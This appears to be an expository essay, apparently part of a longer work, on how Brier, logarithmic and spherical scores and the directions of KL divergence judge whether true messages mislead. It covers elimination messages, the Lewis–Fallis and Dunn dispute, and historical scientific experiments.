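| Credences before and after | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical | Misleading on |
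|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 3/4, 0) | 1.102 to 1.125 | 1.946 to 1.386 | 0.771 to 0.684 | Brier only |
| (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) | 0.490 to 0.406 | 0.693 to 0.734 | 0.286 to 0.206 | Logarithmic only |
| (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.58, 0.42, 0) | 0.375 to 0.353 | 0.693 to 0.545 | 0.184 to 0.190 | Spherical only |

In the top row, the Brier score rises from 54/49 to 18/16, while the logarithmic score falls from ln 7 to ln 4 and the spherical score from 1 − 1/√19 to 1 − 1/√10. If any of the changes in the table is reversed, it is misleading on the other two scores instead.

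Each change could occur in a receiver who hears one true sentence and updates by Bayes' rule. The top row fits a detective who is sure that Tom, Dick or Harry committed a murder and has credences of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 in their guilt. Tom did it. A nurse tells her that Harry was in hospital on the night of the murder, which rules him out and raises her credences to 1/4 for Tom and 3/4 for Dick.

The middle row's example is a patient with a fever who has flu. Her doctor's credences are 0.50 for flu, 0.49 for a kidney infection and 0.01 for malaria. Her husband mentions that she flew home from Mozambique last week. If such a trip is 27 times as likely given malaria as given flu, and 1.8 times as likely given flu as given a kidney infection, the doctor's credences become 0.48 for flu and 0.26 for each of the other two.

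In the bottom row's example, Ana wrote an anonymous memo. Her manager's credences about who wrote it are 0.50 for Ana and 0.25 each for Ben and Carla. Someone points out that the author wrote it in the office on a Tuesday. Ben is in the office every Tuesday, Ana is there on 70% of Tuesdays, and Carla is never there on Tuesdays, so the manager's credences change to 0.58 for Ana, 0.42 for Ben and 0 for Carla.

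### How the scores treat the spread of false credence

The three scores differ in how they depend on the spread of credence over the false states. Let qₜ be the credence in the true state and F the sum of the squared credences in the false states. For a given total credence in the false states, F is smallest when that credence is divided equally among them and largest when one of them has all of it. The Brier score is (1 − qₜ)² + F. The spherical score can be written as 1 − 1/√(1 + F/qₜ²), so it rises exactly when F/qₜ² rises. The logarithmic score, −ln qₜ, does not depend on F.

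When the detective learns that Harry was in hospital, her credence in Tom's guilt rises, which lowers (1 − qₜ)² by 0.172. But most of her credence in Harry's guilt moves to Dick, which raises F by 0.195, so the Brier score gets worse. The spherical score improves because F/qₜ² halves, from 18 to 9.

The doctor's credence in flu falls by 0.02, and the logarithmic score depends only on that credence. On the Brier and spherical scores, this loss is smaller than the gain from no longer placing a credence of 0.49 in one wrong diagnosis, because F drops from 0.240 to 0.135.

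The manager gives the truth a higher probability than before, but she now gives all the remaining probability to Ben. F rises by 0.051 and (1 − qₜ)² falls by 0.074, so the Brier score improves. The spherical score gets worse because F/qₜ² rises from 0.500 to 0.524.

If the credence in the truth rises by a small amount d, the Brier score improves as long as F rises by less than 2(1 − qₜ)d, and the spherical score improves as long as F rises by less than 2(F/qₜ)d. The spherical score therefore allows more concentration than the Brier score when F/(1 − qₜ), the average credence of the false states weighted by their own credences, is greater than qₜ. So the Brier score penalizes concentration more when the falsehoods are on average more credible than the truth, as they are for the detective (3/7 against 1/7), and the spherical score penalizes it more when they are less credible, as they are for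 the manager (1/4 against 1/2).

### The argument that ruling out a falsehood cannot mislead

The nurse's remark is an elimination message, and Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, argue that the Brier score is simply wrong about it. They rely on a principle they had introduced in 2016 and call Elimination, on which every elimination message makes its receiver more accurate. (They later exempt the case where the truth has no credence at all.)

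The logarithmic score satisfies the principle because every surviving state gains credence, including the true one. For the spherical score, F/qₜ² is the sum, over the false states, of the squared ratio of each state's credence to the true state's. An elimination message deletes one term from this sum and leaves the others unchanged, so the score must improve.

Lewis and Fallis find it obvious that a detective who has ruled out Harry and learned nothing to separate Tom from Dick has made progress. They put more weight on scientific method, since much of science consists in eliminating false hypotheses. Suppose that an inquirer begins with one true hypothesis and several false ones, each three times as credible as the true one, and then rules out the false ones one at a time. With n false hypotheses left, her Brier score is

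9n(n + 1)/(3n + 1)².

Her Brier penalty is 1.030 with ten falsehoods left, 1.055 with five, 1.102 with two and 1.125 with one, and drops to 0 once the last is ruled out. Over the same steps, her credence in the truth rises from 1/31 to 1/4 and then to 1. By the Brier score, she gets further from the truth at every step except the last.

The effect depends on how much more credible the falsehoods are than the truth at the start. If each falsehood is at most twice as credible as the truth, then by the same algebra the Brier score falls with every elimination. With two equally credible falsehoods, ruling one out raises the score only if each was more than 1 + √3, or about 2.73, times as credible as the truth. A defender of the Brier score might therefore advise inquirers to start with equal credences. Lewis and Fallis reply that misleading evidence might still lower the credence in the truth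 early on, and later eliminations would then count as further setbacks under the Brier score.

Another defence is that good methods sometimes have bad results, and the detective was unlucky. If a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, someone who updates correctly will become more confident that it is biased towards heads, and everyone agrees that she has been unlucky. But five heads are possible whether or not the coin is biased, and they are most likely if it is biased towards heads. The hospital record rules out Harry, and it is equally likely whether Tom or Dick is guilty. Lewis and Fallis say that it is up to their opponents to explain how such evidence could mislead anyone.

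Before she heard from the nurse, the detective could expect the news to improve her Brier score. This doesn't show that the Brier score measures accuracy, because she could expect the same on any strictly proper score. Lewis and Fallis describe a weighted Brier score that gives the proposition that squirrels eat nuts a weight of 1 and every other proposition a weight of one millionth. This score is also strictly proper, but nobody would use it to measure a person's overall accuracy. An expected improvement on a score is a reason to update only if the score measures accuracy.

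The principle is hardest to defend when someone starts with almost no credence in the truth. Suppose the first of three hypotheses is true, and an elimination takes her credences from (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995) to about (0.002, 0.998, 0). Her Brier score worsens from 1.50 to 1.99, because she is now nearly certain of a falsehood and her credence in the truth has risen by only about 0.001. Lewis and Fallis accept that calling this progress looks absurd if one compares the absolute changes, but they compare ratios, and both credences have roughly doubled.

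### Summing over all propositions

The logarithmic and spherical scores satisfy Elimination only when applied to a partition as a whole. Epistemologists who want to show that credences should obey the probability axioms need scores that also apply to negations and disjunctions. They usually score each proposition separately, as Joyce does, and add up the results. For coherent credences, this only multiplies the Brier score by a constant (2 with three states, 4 with four), but it changes how the other two rules score credences in false states. On the summed logarithmic score, credence c in a falsehood adds a penalty of −ln(1 − c), which grows quickly as c approaches 1.

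Suppose the first of three states is true, and a message eliminates the third, changing credences from (1/10, 8/10, 1/10) to (1/9, 8/9, 0). In the summed logarithmic score, where lower is better, the term for the first state falls from 2.30 to 2.20 and the term for the third falls from 0.11 to 0. But the term for the second state rises from 1.61 to 2.20, so the total rises from 4.02 to 4.39. The summed spherical score can also get worse when a message eliminates a false state. In the detective example, it rises from 1.24 to 1.37.

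Lewis and Fallis prove that this happens with any continuous, strictly proper score that adds up over propositions and treats truth and falsehood symmetrically. Take someone with credence 1/2 in a proposition. Strict propriety means she expects a lower score from 1/2 than from certainty either way. Symmetry means a credence of 1/2 gets the same score whether the proposition is true or false, so that score must be less than halfway between the best and worst scores. Two falsehoods with credence 1/2 each therefore get a lower total score than one falsehood with credence 1 and another with credence 0, so moving from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) makes the score worse when the first state is true. If the first state has a tiny credence instead of none, the move is an elimination message and the score still gets worse.

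They conclude that, among the measures in the literature, some can justify updating by Bayes' rule and others can justify the probability axioms, but none can justify both. Whether a true elimination message can mislead under the logarithmic score depends on how the score is applied. It can mislead if the score is applied to each proposition and summed, but not if the score is applied once to the partition.

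### Falsehoods close to the truth

Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, argues that ruling out a falsehood can mislead if the falsehood was nearly true. His example has three independent questions, which might be whether tomorrow will be rainy, windy and cold. In fact it will be all three. The receiver's credence is 0.8 that it will be dry, windy and cold, which is wrong on one point, and 0.19 that it will be rainy, calm and warm, which is wrong on two. She divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other three possibilities with rain. Someone then tells her truthfully that it will rain. Her credence in rain rises from 0.2 to 1, but her credences in wind and in cold both fall from 0.81 to 0.03, which Dunn calls "a bad trade".

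The message ruled out one false state and kept the ratios between the other probabilities fixed, so the logarithmic and spherical scores improve. The Brier score over the eight possible kinds of weather gets worse, as Dunn thinks it should. But it gets worse by just as much if tomorrow will be rainy, calm and cold, even though the receiver is then right about two questions instead of one. This is because the Brier score doesn't depend on how much the false states have in common with the true one.

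Dunn's remedy is to score each proposition separately with a strictly proper score and take a weighted sum of the results. If only rain, wind and cold (and their negations) have much weight, both the Brier and the logarithmic versions count the message as misleading when tomorrow is rainy, windy and cold, and as informative when it is rainy, calm and cold.

Some propositions have to count for more than others, as Dunn learned from the philosopher Graham Oddie. Suppose it will be rainy and windy. Intuitively, "rainy but calm" is closer to the truth than "dry and calm". But among all the propositions one can build from rain and wind, each description implies three that are true and could have been false. For example, "dry and calm" correctly implies that there will be either both rain and wind or neither. If every proposition has the same weight, the score doesn't reflect closeness to the truth.

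Dunn lets the interests of the receiver or the judge fix the weights, and this can change the verdict on a message. Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.1 in rain with wind, which is what will happen, and 0.3 in each of the other three combinations. She then receives a message that rules out "neither". Her credence in rain rises from 0.4 to 0.57, as does her credence in wind, so she has improved if those two predictions are what matter. But her credence that there will be both or neither drops from 0.4 to 0.14, so she has got worse if what matters is whether rain and wind go together. The same message is the step in the sequence described by Lewis and Fallis after which two false hypotheses are still not ruled out.

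Lewis and Fallis say that Elimination is about accuracy alone, and that a measure combining accuracy with closeness to the truth is a different thing. They don't deny that closeness to the truth matters. Schoenfield (2022), who also defends weighted scores, holds that the weights only reflect how much one cares about being accurate on each proposition.

In any case, closeness to the truth can't explain the verdict on the detective, because "Dick did it" is no closer to the truth than "Harry did it". Dunn defends the Brier score here too. He thinks accuracy requires high credence in truths and low credence in falsehoods, and that someone who is certain of one falsehood does worse at the second than someone who spreads the same credence over several. The detective has less total credence in falsehoods than before, but too much of it is on Dick. Proper scores differ on how much is too much,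 and Dunn doesn't say which is right.

In reply, Lewis and Fallis accept for the sake of argument that concentration is bad in itself. They agree that the detective would have become less accurate if she had moved from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/7, 6/7, 0), but they object to the size of the penalty. In one of their examples, a message rules out two falsehoods, one far from the truth and one close to it, and their credence goes to the truth and to another falsehood as close as the second. The Brier score still rises, from 1 to 9/8, and the version weighted by closeness rises from 80/144 to 81/144. They also propose an exact dividing line, where moving from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) makes no difference to accuracy when the first state is true. The spherical score meets this condition because it gives both credence vectors its worst score, 1. It therefore implies that concentrating credence on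 one falsehood does not reduce accuracy when the truth has no credence, which Lewis and Fallis admit is unintuitive.

Brian Knab and Miriam Schoenfield took a more radical position in a 2015 blog post, *A Strange Thing about the Brier Score*, which also used an example about how credence is distributed among false theories. They defended a principle, quoted by Dunn, that they call "Falsity Distributions Don't Matter", according to which accuracy depends only on the total credence in the true theory and the total credence in the false ones. The partition-based logarithmic score satisfies this principle, but the Brier and spherical scores do not. On this view the nurse and the manager's informant misled no one, but the patient's husband misled the doctor because he lowered her credence in flu by 0.02, even though he also stopped her from giving a kidney infection nearly even odds. This seems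 hard to accept, at least for anyone who thinks that 0.49 on one wrong answer is worse than 0.26 on each of two.

### Ratios and differences

Park's *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness* questions the comparison of ratios. Both sides could accept his starting principle, that a message doesn't make beliefs less accurate if it favours no falsehood over the truth. Favouring no falsehood can mean that no false state's credence grows by a larger factor than the true state's, or that none grows by a larger amount. The nurse's remark multiplied the credences in Tom and Dick by 7/4, but it added 0.107 to Tom's and 0.321 to Dick's, so it favoured Dick on the second reading.

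Park's results, combined with those of Fallis and Lewis, show which scores satisfy each version of the principle:

| Score | Compared by factor | Compared by amount |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | No | Yes |
| Logarithmic | Yes | Yes |
| Spherical | Yes | No |
| Summed logarithmic | No | Yes |
| Summed spherical | No | No |

His counterexample for the spherical score is a change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0). The true state and the remaining false state each gain 0.05, yet the spherical score, where higher is worse, rises from 0.047 to 0.051. The manager's informant produced the same kind of reversal, but in that case the false state gained more than the true one by either comparison.

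Park argues that both comparisons capture the effect of evidence apart from a person's earlier credences. His test is whether the same two effects lead to the same final credences in either order. Both comparisons pass, though he notes that passing is necessary but not sufficient. One reason to prefer factors is that Bayes' rule multiplies each credence by a factor proportional to how likely the message was in that state. Two receivers who agree on those likelihoods will therefore agree about which states the message favoured by factor, even if their starting credences differ. They may disagree about which states it favoured by amount, because the amounts also depend on their starting credences.

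Park's case against factors uses a lottery that will go ahead only if a card drawn from a deck is a heart. You hold a ticket and learn that the card isn't black. In fact, it is a heart and your ticket will win. What you learn doubles your credence in "a heart, and my ticket wins", just as it doubles your credence in "a diamond". Park finds this counterintuitive, because "a heart, and my ticket wins" is much more specific and should be harder to support. If the ticket has one chance in a hundred, the Brier score rises from 1.369 to 1.485, and if it has an even chance, the score falls from 1.094 to 0.875. The change switches from a rise to a fall at a chance of about 0.152. Park counts this sensitivity in favour of the Brier score. But learning the colour of the card told you nothing about whether your ticket would win if the lottery went ahead. The Brier score rises in the first case because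 your credence in the truth started lower relative to the alternatives, and Lewis and Fallis object to this same feature.

He also proposes a weaker version of Elimination, which applies only when the surviving states have equal credences, and says that every strictly proper score satisfies it. His proof assumes that the score is symmetric. Without that assumption the claim is false, and the weighted Brier score in the shell game is a counterexample.

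### Cases from the history of science

In their 2024 paper, Lewis and colleagues try to show that the problem also arises outside examples about invented detectives. They describe experiments that eliminated one false hypothesis but left another that had more credence than the true one. They chose the credences themselves to represent those of a well-informed scientist of the time.

| Episode | True hypothesis | Surviving falsehood | Eliminated falsehood | Credences before | Brier score |
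|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson and Morley's ether experiment, 1887 | No ether | Earth drags the ether along | Stationary ether | (0.04, 0.48, 0.48) | 1.38 to 1.69 |
| Foucault's measurement of light in water, 1850 | Photons | Huygens's waves | Newton's particles | (0.04, 0.76, 0.20) | 1.54 to 1.81 |
| Semmelweis on childbed fever, 1840s | Microbes | Particles from corpses | Bad air | (0.01, 0.19, 0.80) | 1.66 to 1.81 |
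| Tests of the MMR vaccine and autism, from 1999 | Environmental causes, but not the vaccine | No environmental causes | The vaccine | (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | 0.555 to 0.562 |

In an earlier version of the paper, Lewis and colleagues argue that such cases should be common. Scientists sensibly design experiments to decide between the hypotheses they find most plausible, but often none of those hypotheses is true. If the Brier score measures epistemic progress, a great many successful experiments left scientists epistemically worse off.

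The vaccine case is the most useful for the dispute with Dunn because nobody in it becomes nearly certain of a falsehood. Credence in the surviving false hypothesis rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. Lewis and colleagues give a more extreme example with eleven hypotheses, where the true one has credence 0.095, nine false ones have 0.1 each and the last has 0.005. Ruling out the last one raises the Brier score from 0.90905 to 0.90907, and no falsehood ends up much above 0.1. In general, ruling out a falsehood with very little credence raises the Brier score whenever the surviving falsehoods have more credence on average than the truth, with the average weighted as before. Dunn's explanation, that too much credence has gone to one falsehood, hardly fits these examples. But the increases are tiny, and a defender of the Brier score could say that the messages are almost neutral by that measure.

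Weighting by closeness to the truth works for only some of the historical cases. It works for Semmelweis, whose theory was at least right that doctors carried the disease on their hands. When the score counts only whether hands transmit the disease and whether microbes cause it, it falls from 3.264 to 1.960. Weighting fails for Foucault because the wave and particle theories were each half right, and with the same weighting the score still rises from 1.312 to 1.904. It can't be applied to the ether experiment, because the question of whether the Earth drags the ether along arises only if the ether exists.

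Lewis and colleagues conclude that either the Brier score doesn't measure accuracy or accuracy isn't the only thing that makes beliefs better. They favour the second option, pluralism about epistemic value. A pluralist can keep the Brier score as a measure of accuracy and say that these experiments advanced science in some other way. If a misleading message is one that makes its receiver less accurate, Michelson and Morley's true result could then have misled physicists while advancing physics. The historical cases count against the Brier score as a test for misleading messages only if the progress they brought has to be a gain in accuracy.

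### Speakers who say only true things

The dispute over elimination messages is mainly about whether to compare gains in credence by factor or by amount, and how bad it is to concentrate false credence on one state. Someone who compares by factor and thinks that such concentration is harmless, or that it does less harm as credence in the truth shrinks, will accept Elimination. On that view, a speaker who sends only elimination messages can't mislead anyone, whatever the receiver believed beforehand. Under the Brier score or either of the summed scores, she can mislead a receiver, depending on the receiver's credences, which she may not know.

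The Brier and logarithmic scores can disagree about a message that only rules out a false state. Suppose a receiver has credences of (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) in three states, the first state is true, and the speaker can rule out either false state but not both. Ruling out the second changes her credences to (1/2, 0, 1/2) and improves her Brier score from 0.875 to 0.5 (lower is better). Ruling out the third changes them to (1/3, 2/3, 0) and worsens the score to 0.889. Both messages improve her logarithmic score, by 0.69 and 0.29 nats respectively. A judge who uses the logarithmic score and compares the receiver's beliefs only with her earlier ones will therefore never object to a speaker who rules out the less probable false state, even if he chose that message through poor judgment or with bad intentions. To detect the problem, the judge has to compare his message with the other one he could have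 sent, as Sobel does in his definition of deception.

Tom, the murderer, might himself tell the detective about Harry's stay in hospital. If she charges anyone whose guilt she finds more than 60% likely, she will then charge Dick, who is innocent. The logarithmic and spherical scores still count Tom's statement as informative. The Brier score counts it as misleading, but, as with the firefly's signal, that depends on how the states are divided. If the only states are that Tom did it and that he didn't, her credence in the truth rises from 1/7 to 1/4, and every strictly proper score improves.

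Few real statements are pure elimination messages. The detective might wonder why Tom is so keen to clear Harry, and considering his motives would change the ratio of her probabilities for Tom and Dick. The husband who mentioned Mozambique and the colleague who mentioned Tuesday also told the truth, yet each misled according to one of the scores that satisfy Elimination. The principle therefore doesn't imply that true statements never mislead, because it covers only statements that are neutral between the states they leave open.

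Under the Brier score, whether someone misleads can also depend on whether one judges each sentence or the whole conversation. A teacher might rule out ten false hypotheses one at a time, each of them initially three times as credible to her student as the true one. By the Brier score, each of her first nine statements misleads him, and together they raise his score from 1.030 to 1.125. The tenth leaves him certain of the truth and lowers his score to 0. If she rules out all ten in a single statement, she doesn't mislead him at all. Under the logarithmic and spherical scores, each of the ten separate statements helps him.

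## Which direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence to use

The regret of the logarithmic score is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and its value depends on which set of credences comes first. For credences a and b over the same states,

D(a‖b) = Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ).

Each term of the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the logarithm of a ratio between two credences, weighted by the first. The car seller had a credence of 0.7 that the gearbox was failing, and he left the buyer with a credence of 0.2. Putting his credences first gives 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) = 0.58 nats. Putting hers first gives 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.53 nats. The gap is much wider for (0.5, 0.5) and (0.99, 0.01), where the two orders give 1.61 and 0.64 nats.

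If p is the benchmark and q is the receiver's credences, forward KL is D(p‖q) and reverse KL is D(q‖p). The seller's remark raised forward KL from 0.08 to 0.58 and reverse KL from 0.09 to 0.53, so he misled the buyer by either measure, though the two directions don't always agree.

### How far a message moves someone

Skyrms measures the amount of information in a signal with a third KL divergence, from the receiver's new credences to her old ones, D(new‖old). For the buyer, who went from 0.5 to 0.2, it is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.19 nats. The formula has no benchmark, so the amount is the same whether the gearbox is failing or sound. It would also be 0.19 nats if the remark had moved her to 0.8 instead.

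Neyman interprets D(new‖old) as the gain in accuracy that the receiver, judging by her new credences, expects from having changed her mind. It can't be negative, so anyone who believes a lie will think that she has learned something. Averaged over all the messages a receiver might hear, D(new‖old) equals her expected gain in accuracy on the logarithmic score, but for a single message it doesn't show whether her credences moved closer to the truth.

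Some recent theories of communication use the same quantity. Weinberger (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information*, defines the meaning of a message for a decision as the divergence between the probabilities before and after it. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) measures the utility of an utterance similarly. But if a listener has credence 0.9 in the truth, an utterance that makes him certain of it carries ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, while one that makes him certain of the falsehood carries ln 10 = 2.303 nats, about 22 times as much. The measure is therefore safe only where one can assume that the speaker is cooperative. *Conversational Implicatures* also suggests measuring how efficiently an utterance aligns the listener's interpretation with what the speaker meant, which at least allows the interpretation to be right or wrong.

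In a related objection to Skyrms, Godfrey-Smith argues that a receiver who can learn from a signal how the world probably is doesn't also need to know how much the probabilities changed. He therefore suggests treating the new probabilities as the signal's content, which one can then compare with the truth. Fallis and Lewis add that Skyrms, who already uses KL divergence, could naturally have measured it from the truth to the receiver's probabilities. A signal would then mislead if and only if it lowered the probability of the true state.

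### When the truth is known

If the benchmark is certainty of the true state, forward KL is the logarithmic score. Reverse KL is infinite for every receiver who isn't certain of the truth, because each false state j to which she gives some credence contributes an infinite term, qⱼ ln(qⱼ/0). It stays infinite whether a message raises her credence in the truth from 0.01 to 0.99 or lowers it from 0.99 to 0.01, so it doesn't distinguish the two messages.

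With a benchmark just short of certainty, reverse KL gives the right verdict, but the amount by which a misleading remark raises it depends on how close to certainty the benchmark is. Suppose the gearbox is failing and the seller's remark lowers the buyer's probability of that from 0.5 to 0.2. With a benchmark of 0.99, the remark raises forward KL by 0.90 and reverse KL by 1.57. With a benchmark of 0.9999, the rises are 0.92 and 2.96. As the benchmark approaches 1, the rise in forward KL approaches 0.916, the rise on the logarithmic score, while the rise in reverse KL grows without limit.

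### When the speaker is unsure

A seed merchant has credence 0.9 that any given seed will germinate, and he treats the seeds as independent. A gardener's credence is 0.75. The merchant tells her that practically every seed comes up, and her credence rises to 0.99.

| Gardener's credence | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.072 | 0.092 |
| 0.99 | 0.144 | 0.071 |

By forward KL the merchant misled her, but by reverse KL he brought her closer to his own view. The two disagree mainly because of the possibility that a seed fails, to which he gives credence 0.1 and she now gives 0.01. Forward KL multiplies ln 10 by his credence, which adds 0.230 to the divergence. Reverse KL multiplies −ln 10 by her credence, which subtracts only 0.023. In general, forward KL penalizes a receiver for neglecting possibilities that have appreciable probability under the benchmark, while reverse KL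 penalizes her for giving appreciable probability to those that have almost none.

Both directions limit how far he can exaggerate, since forward KL counts him as misleading her once her probability rises above about 0.977, and reverse KL does so above about 0.997. Reverse KL's leniency here isn't absurd in itself, because her Brier regret also falls, from 0.045 to 0.016.

With three states, however, a message can be misleading by all three standard scores and still count as helpful by reverse KL. Suppose a plumber thinks a leak comes from the boiler or the shower, with credence 0.49 in each and 0.02 in the roof. The homeowner has no idea and gives each 1/3. He tells her it's the boiler, and her credences become 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Her forward KL rises from 0.32 to 1.24, and her Brier and spherical regrets rise too. But her reverse KL falls from 0.68 to 0.58, because her credence in the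 roof now matches his, and her error about the shower is weighted by her own credence in it, which is only 0.02. Presenting one of two live possibilities as settled is a common way to mislead people.

Reverse KL is more appealing when a speaker makes a listener more confident of something the speaker considers almost certainly false. Suppose the speaker's credence that a bank will fail is 0.001, and he raises a depositor's credence from 0.01 to 0.3. Reverse KL rises from 0.01 to 1.46, while forward KL rises only from 0.01 to 0.35. Someone who thinks that spreading baseless fears is especially bad might prefer reverse KL. But forward KL also counts the message as misleading, so this case gives no reason to change the verdict.

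### Why no scoring rule has reverse KL as its regret

Take any scoring rule S and two receivers with credences q and r. Subtracting one receiver's regret from the other's cancels the inaccuracy that the benchmark p expects of itself, which leaves

Σ pᵢ [S(q, i) − S(r, i)].

The brackets don't contain p, so the difference is linear in the benchmark probabilities. For reverse KL, the corresponding difference is

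Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ − Σ rᵢ ln rᵢ − Σ (qᵢ − rᵢ) ln pᵢ.

The last sum contains the logarithms of the benchmark probabilities, so it isn't linear in p unless q = r. Reverse KL is therefore not the regret of any scoring rule.

The gardener's two credences show this in numbers. The table gives the divergence at 0.99 minus the divergence at 0.75, for three possible benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Difference in forward KL | Difference in reverse KL |
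|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.471 | 0.506 |
| 0.7 | 0.771 | 0.303 |
| 0.9 | 0.072 | −0.021 |

If the difference were linear, the middle figure would be halfway between the other two. It is for forward KL, but not for reverse KL, where the halfway point is 0.243.

With three or more states, no scoring rule gives the same verdicts as reverse KL. Under a scoring rule, the benchmarks at which two receivers have equal regret, if any exist, form a straight line across the triangle of possible credences over three states. Under reverse KL, receivers with credences (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) have equal regret whenever p₁² = 1.6875 p₂p₃, which is a curve.

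This matters in practice because a judge often sees only outcomes. If the gardener sows enough seeds, she can compare the average logarithmic scores of different credences to find which has the lower forward KL, without knowing the true germination rate. She has no similar score to average for reverse KL. Replacing the benchmark with the observed frequencies doesn't reliably work either. If all her first ten seeds come up, the observed frequency of failure is 0, and reverse KL is infinite unless she was already certain that every seed would germinate.

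Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, consider the same problem for climate simulations. They call a divergence proper for a given sample size if a forecaster whose report is compared with the observed frequencies can expect to do best by reporting the distribution they believe. They prove that every divergence derived from a proper score is proper at every sample size. They count KL among these divergences, but the formula they print puts the forecast first, while their own definition requires the observations to come first.

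### A symmetric compromise

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids choosing a direction. It compares p and q with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2 and averages the results:

JS(p, q) = ½D(p‖m) + ½D(q‖m).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) is the same if p and q are swapped. It compares each of them with their midpoint, which gives some probability to every state that either p or q does, so no term is infinite and the total never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. When the truth is known, JS depends only on the credence in the true state and falls as that credence rises. JS and the logarithmic score therefore count the same messages as misleading, although the logarithmic score's penalties are unbounded. JS also counts the seed merchant's claim as misleading, because the claim raises it slightly, from 0.0200 to 0.0224.

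Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is not proper. Savage's result about symmetric divergences implies this, since JS is symmetric but isn't the Brier score's divergence. Suppose a speaker has credence 0.7 in a proposition. He calculates the JS divergence between the receiver's credences and certainty in the truth, once for the case where the proposition is true and once for the case where it is false, and averages the results by his own credences. He expects 0.185 if she shares his 0.7, but 0.179 if she holds 0.82, so on this measure he should exaggerate. If he instead compares her credences directly with his own, JS is lowest when she matches him. For a strictly proper score, these two procedures always rank receivers the same way, but with JS, a speaker who brings his audience to his own credences can expect a worse result when they are compared with the outcome.

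The Hellinger distance, which is also bounded and symmetric, has this fault too. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues consider a forecaster who believes that an event has probability 0.25. She expects a Hellinger distance of 0.45 from a single outcome if she reports that probability, and 0.38 if she reports 0.10. In their simulations, reporting 0.10 still does better with some larger samples, including a sample of ten.

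### What the directions mean in coding and testing

In coding theory, the best code gives each outcome a description of about −log₂(its probability) bits, so more frequent outcomes get shorter descriptions. Suppose seeds germinate at the merchant's rate of 0.9, and someone records the results in a code designed for the gardener's credences. The code wastes D(p‖q) bits per seed, which is forward KL in base 2. Over 1,000 seeds, it wastes about 105 bits if her credence is 0.75 and 208 if it is 0.99. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) interprets forward KL in the same way, with scores in place of code lengths.

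Reverse KL is the waste in a code designed for the merchant's credences when the seeds germinate at the rate the gardener believes in. If the merchant's rate is correct, this waste never occurs. It is only what the gardener would expect to lose by adopting his view. Reverse KL therefore measures how mistaken the merchant seems to the gardener, not how far he has misled her.

Reverse KL has a more useful meaning in hypothesis testing. Suppose a tester has n independent observations, all from P or all from Q, and wants to keep the chance of rejecting P when it is true below a fixed level, such as 5%. By Stein's lemma, the probability that the best such test accepts P when Q is true shrinks roughly as e^(−nD(P‖Q)).

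Let P be the gardener's belief about her seeds and Q their true germination rate. The chance that she keeps her mistaken belief after testing it on n seeds shrinks at a rate equal to reverse KL. To reduce that chance to 1%, she needs about 50 seeds if she believes the germination rate is 0.75 and about 65 if she believes it is 0.99. These figures ignore the slower-changing factors that the lemma leaves out.

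This connection between reverse KL and deception is real, but it doesn't support using reverse KL to decide whether a message misled. The merchant's claim lowered reverse KL because it replaced one error with another that the listener will take longer to notice. A low value can mean that her belief is nearly right, or that it is wrong in a way that is hard to detect, which would suit a dishonest speaker.

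When statisticians approximate a complicated distribution with a simple one, they often minimize reverse KL, which puts the simple distribution first, because they can easily sample from that distribution to estimate the average. This convenience has no bearing on whether a message misled someone.

### Models of speakers and deceivers

Models of honest communication generally put the speaker's credences first. In Rational Speech Act models, a speaker chooses an utterance by how well a literal-minded listener would recover what she means, minus the cost of saying it. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) starts with a speaker who knows the true state, and whose utility is the logarithm of the listener's credence in it. To allow for a speaker who is unsure, it replaces this with minus the forward KL from her beliefs to the listener's. (It calls the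 quantity "KL" but includes the minus sign in its formula, so higher is better.)

*On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) gives a reason for putting the speaker's credences first. Her credences come from a truthful observation, so she can judge better than the listener how surprised each of them should expect to be when they learn the facts. This matches Neyman's general advice to put the better-informed belief first. The argument works only if the speaker is better informed. When a confused speaker talks to an expert, the speaker's credences are a poor benchmark in either direction of the divergence.

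The direction also affects what an honest speaker should say. *Explaining vague language* (2024) uses forward KL to argue that a vague sentence can sometimes bring the listener closer to the speaker's beliefs than any precise one. Suppose a host has credence 0.6 that 20 people came to her party, 0.15 each for 19 and 21, and 0.05 each for 18 and 22. If she says "between 18 and 22" and the listener gives each number the same credence, the forward KL is 0.43. "Between 19 and 21" makes the forward KL infinite, because it rules out two numbers that she thinks possible. If "around 20" leaves the listener with credences of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9 for 18 through 22, the forward KL is 0.15.

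Reverse KL also favours "around 20", but it ranks the two precise sentences the other way, with 0.34 for "between 19 and 21" and 0.45 for "between 18 and 22". On this measure, a speaker who had to choose between those two would do better to say "between 19 and 21", even though that sentence denies possibilities to which she gives a total credence of 0.1.

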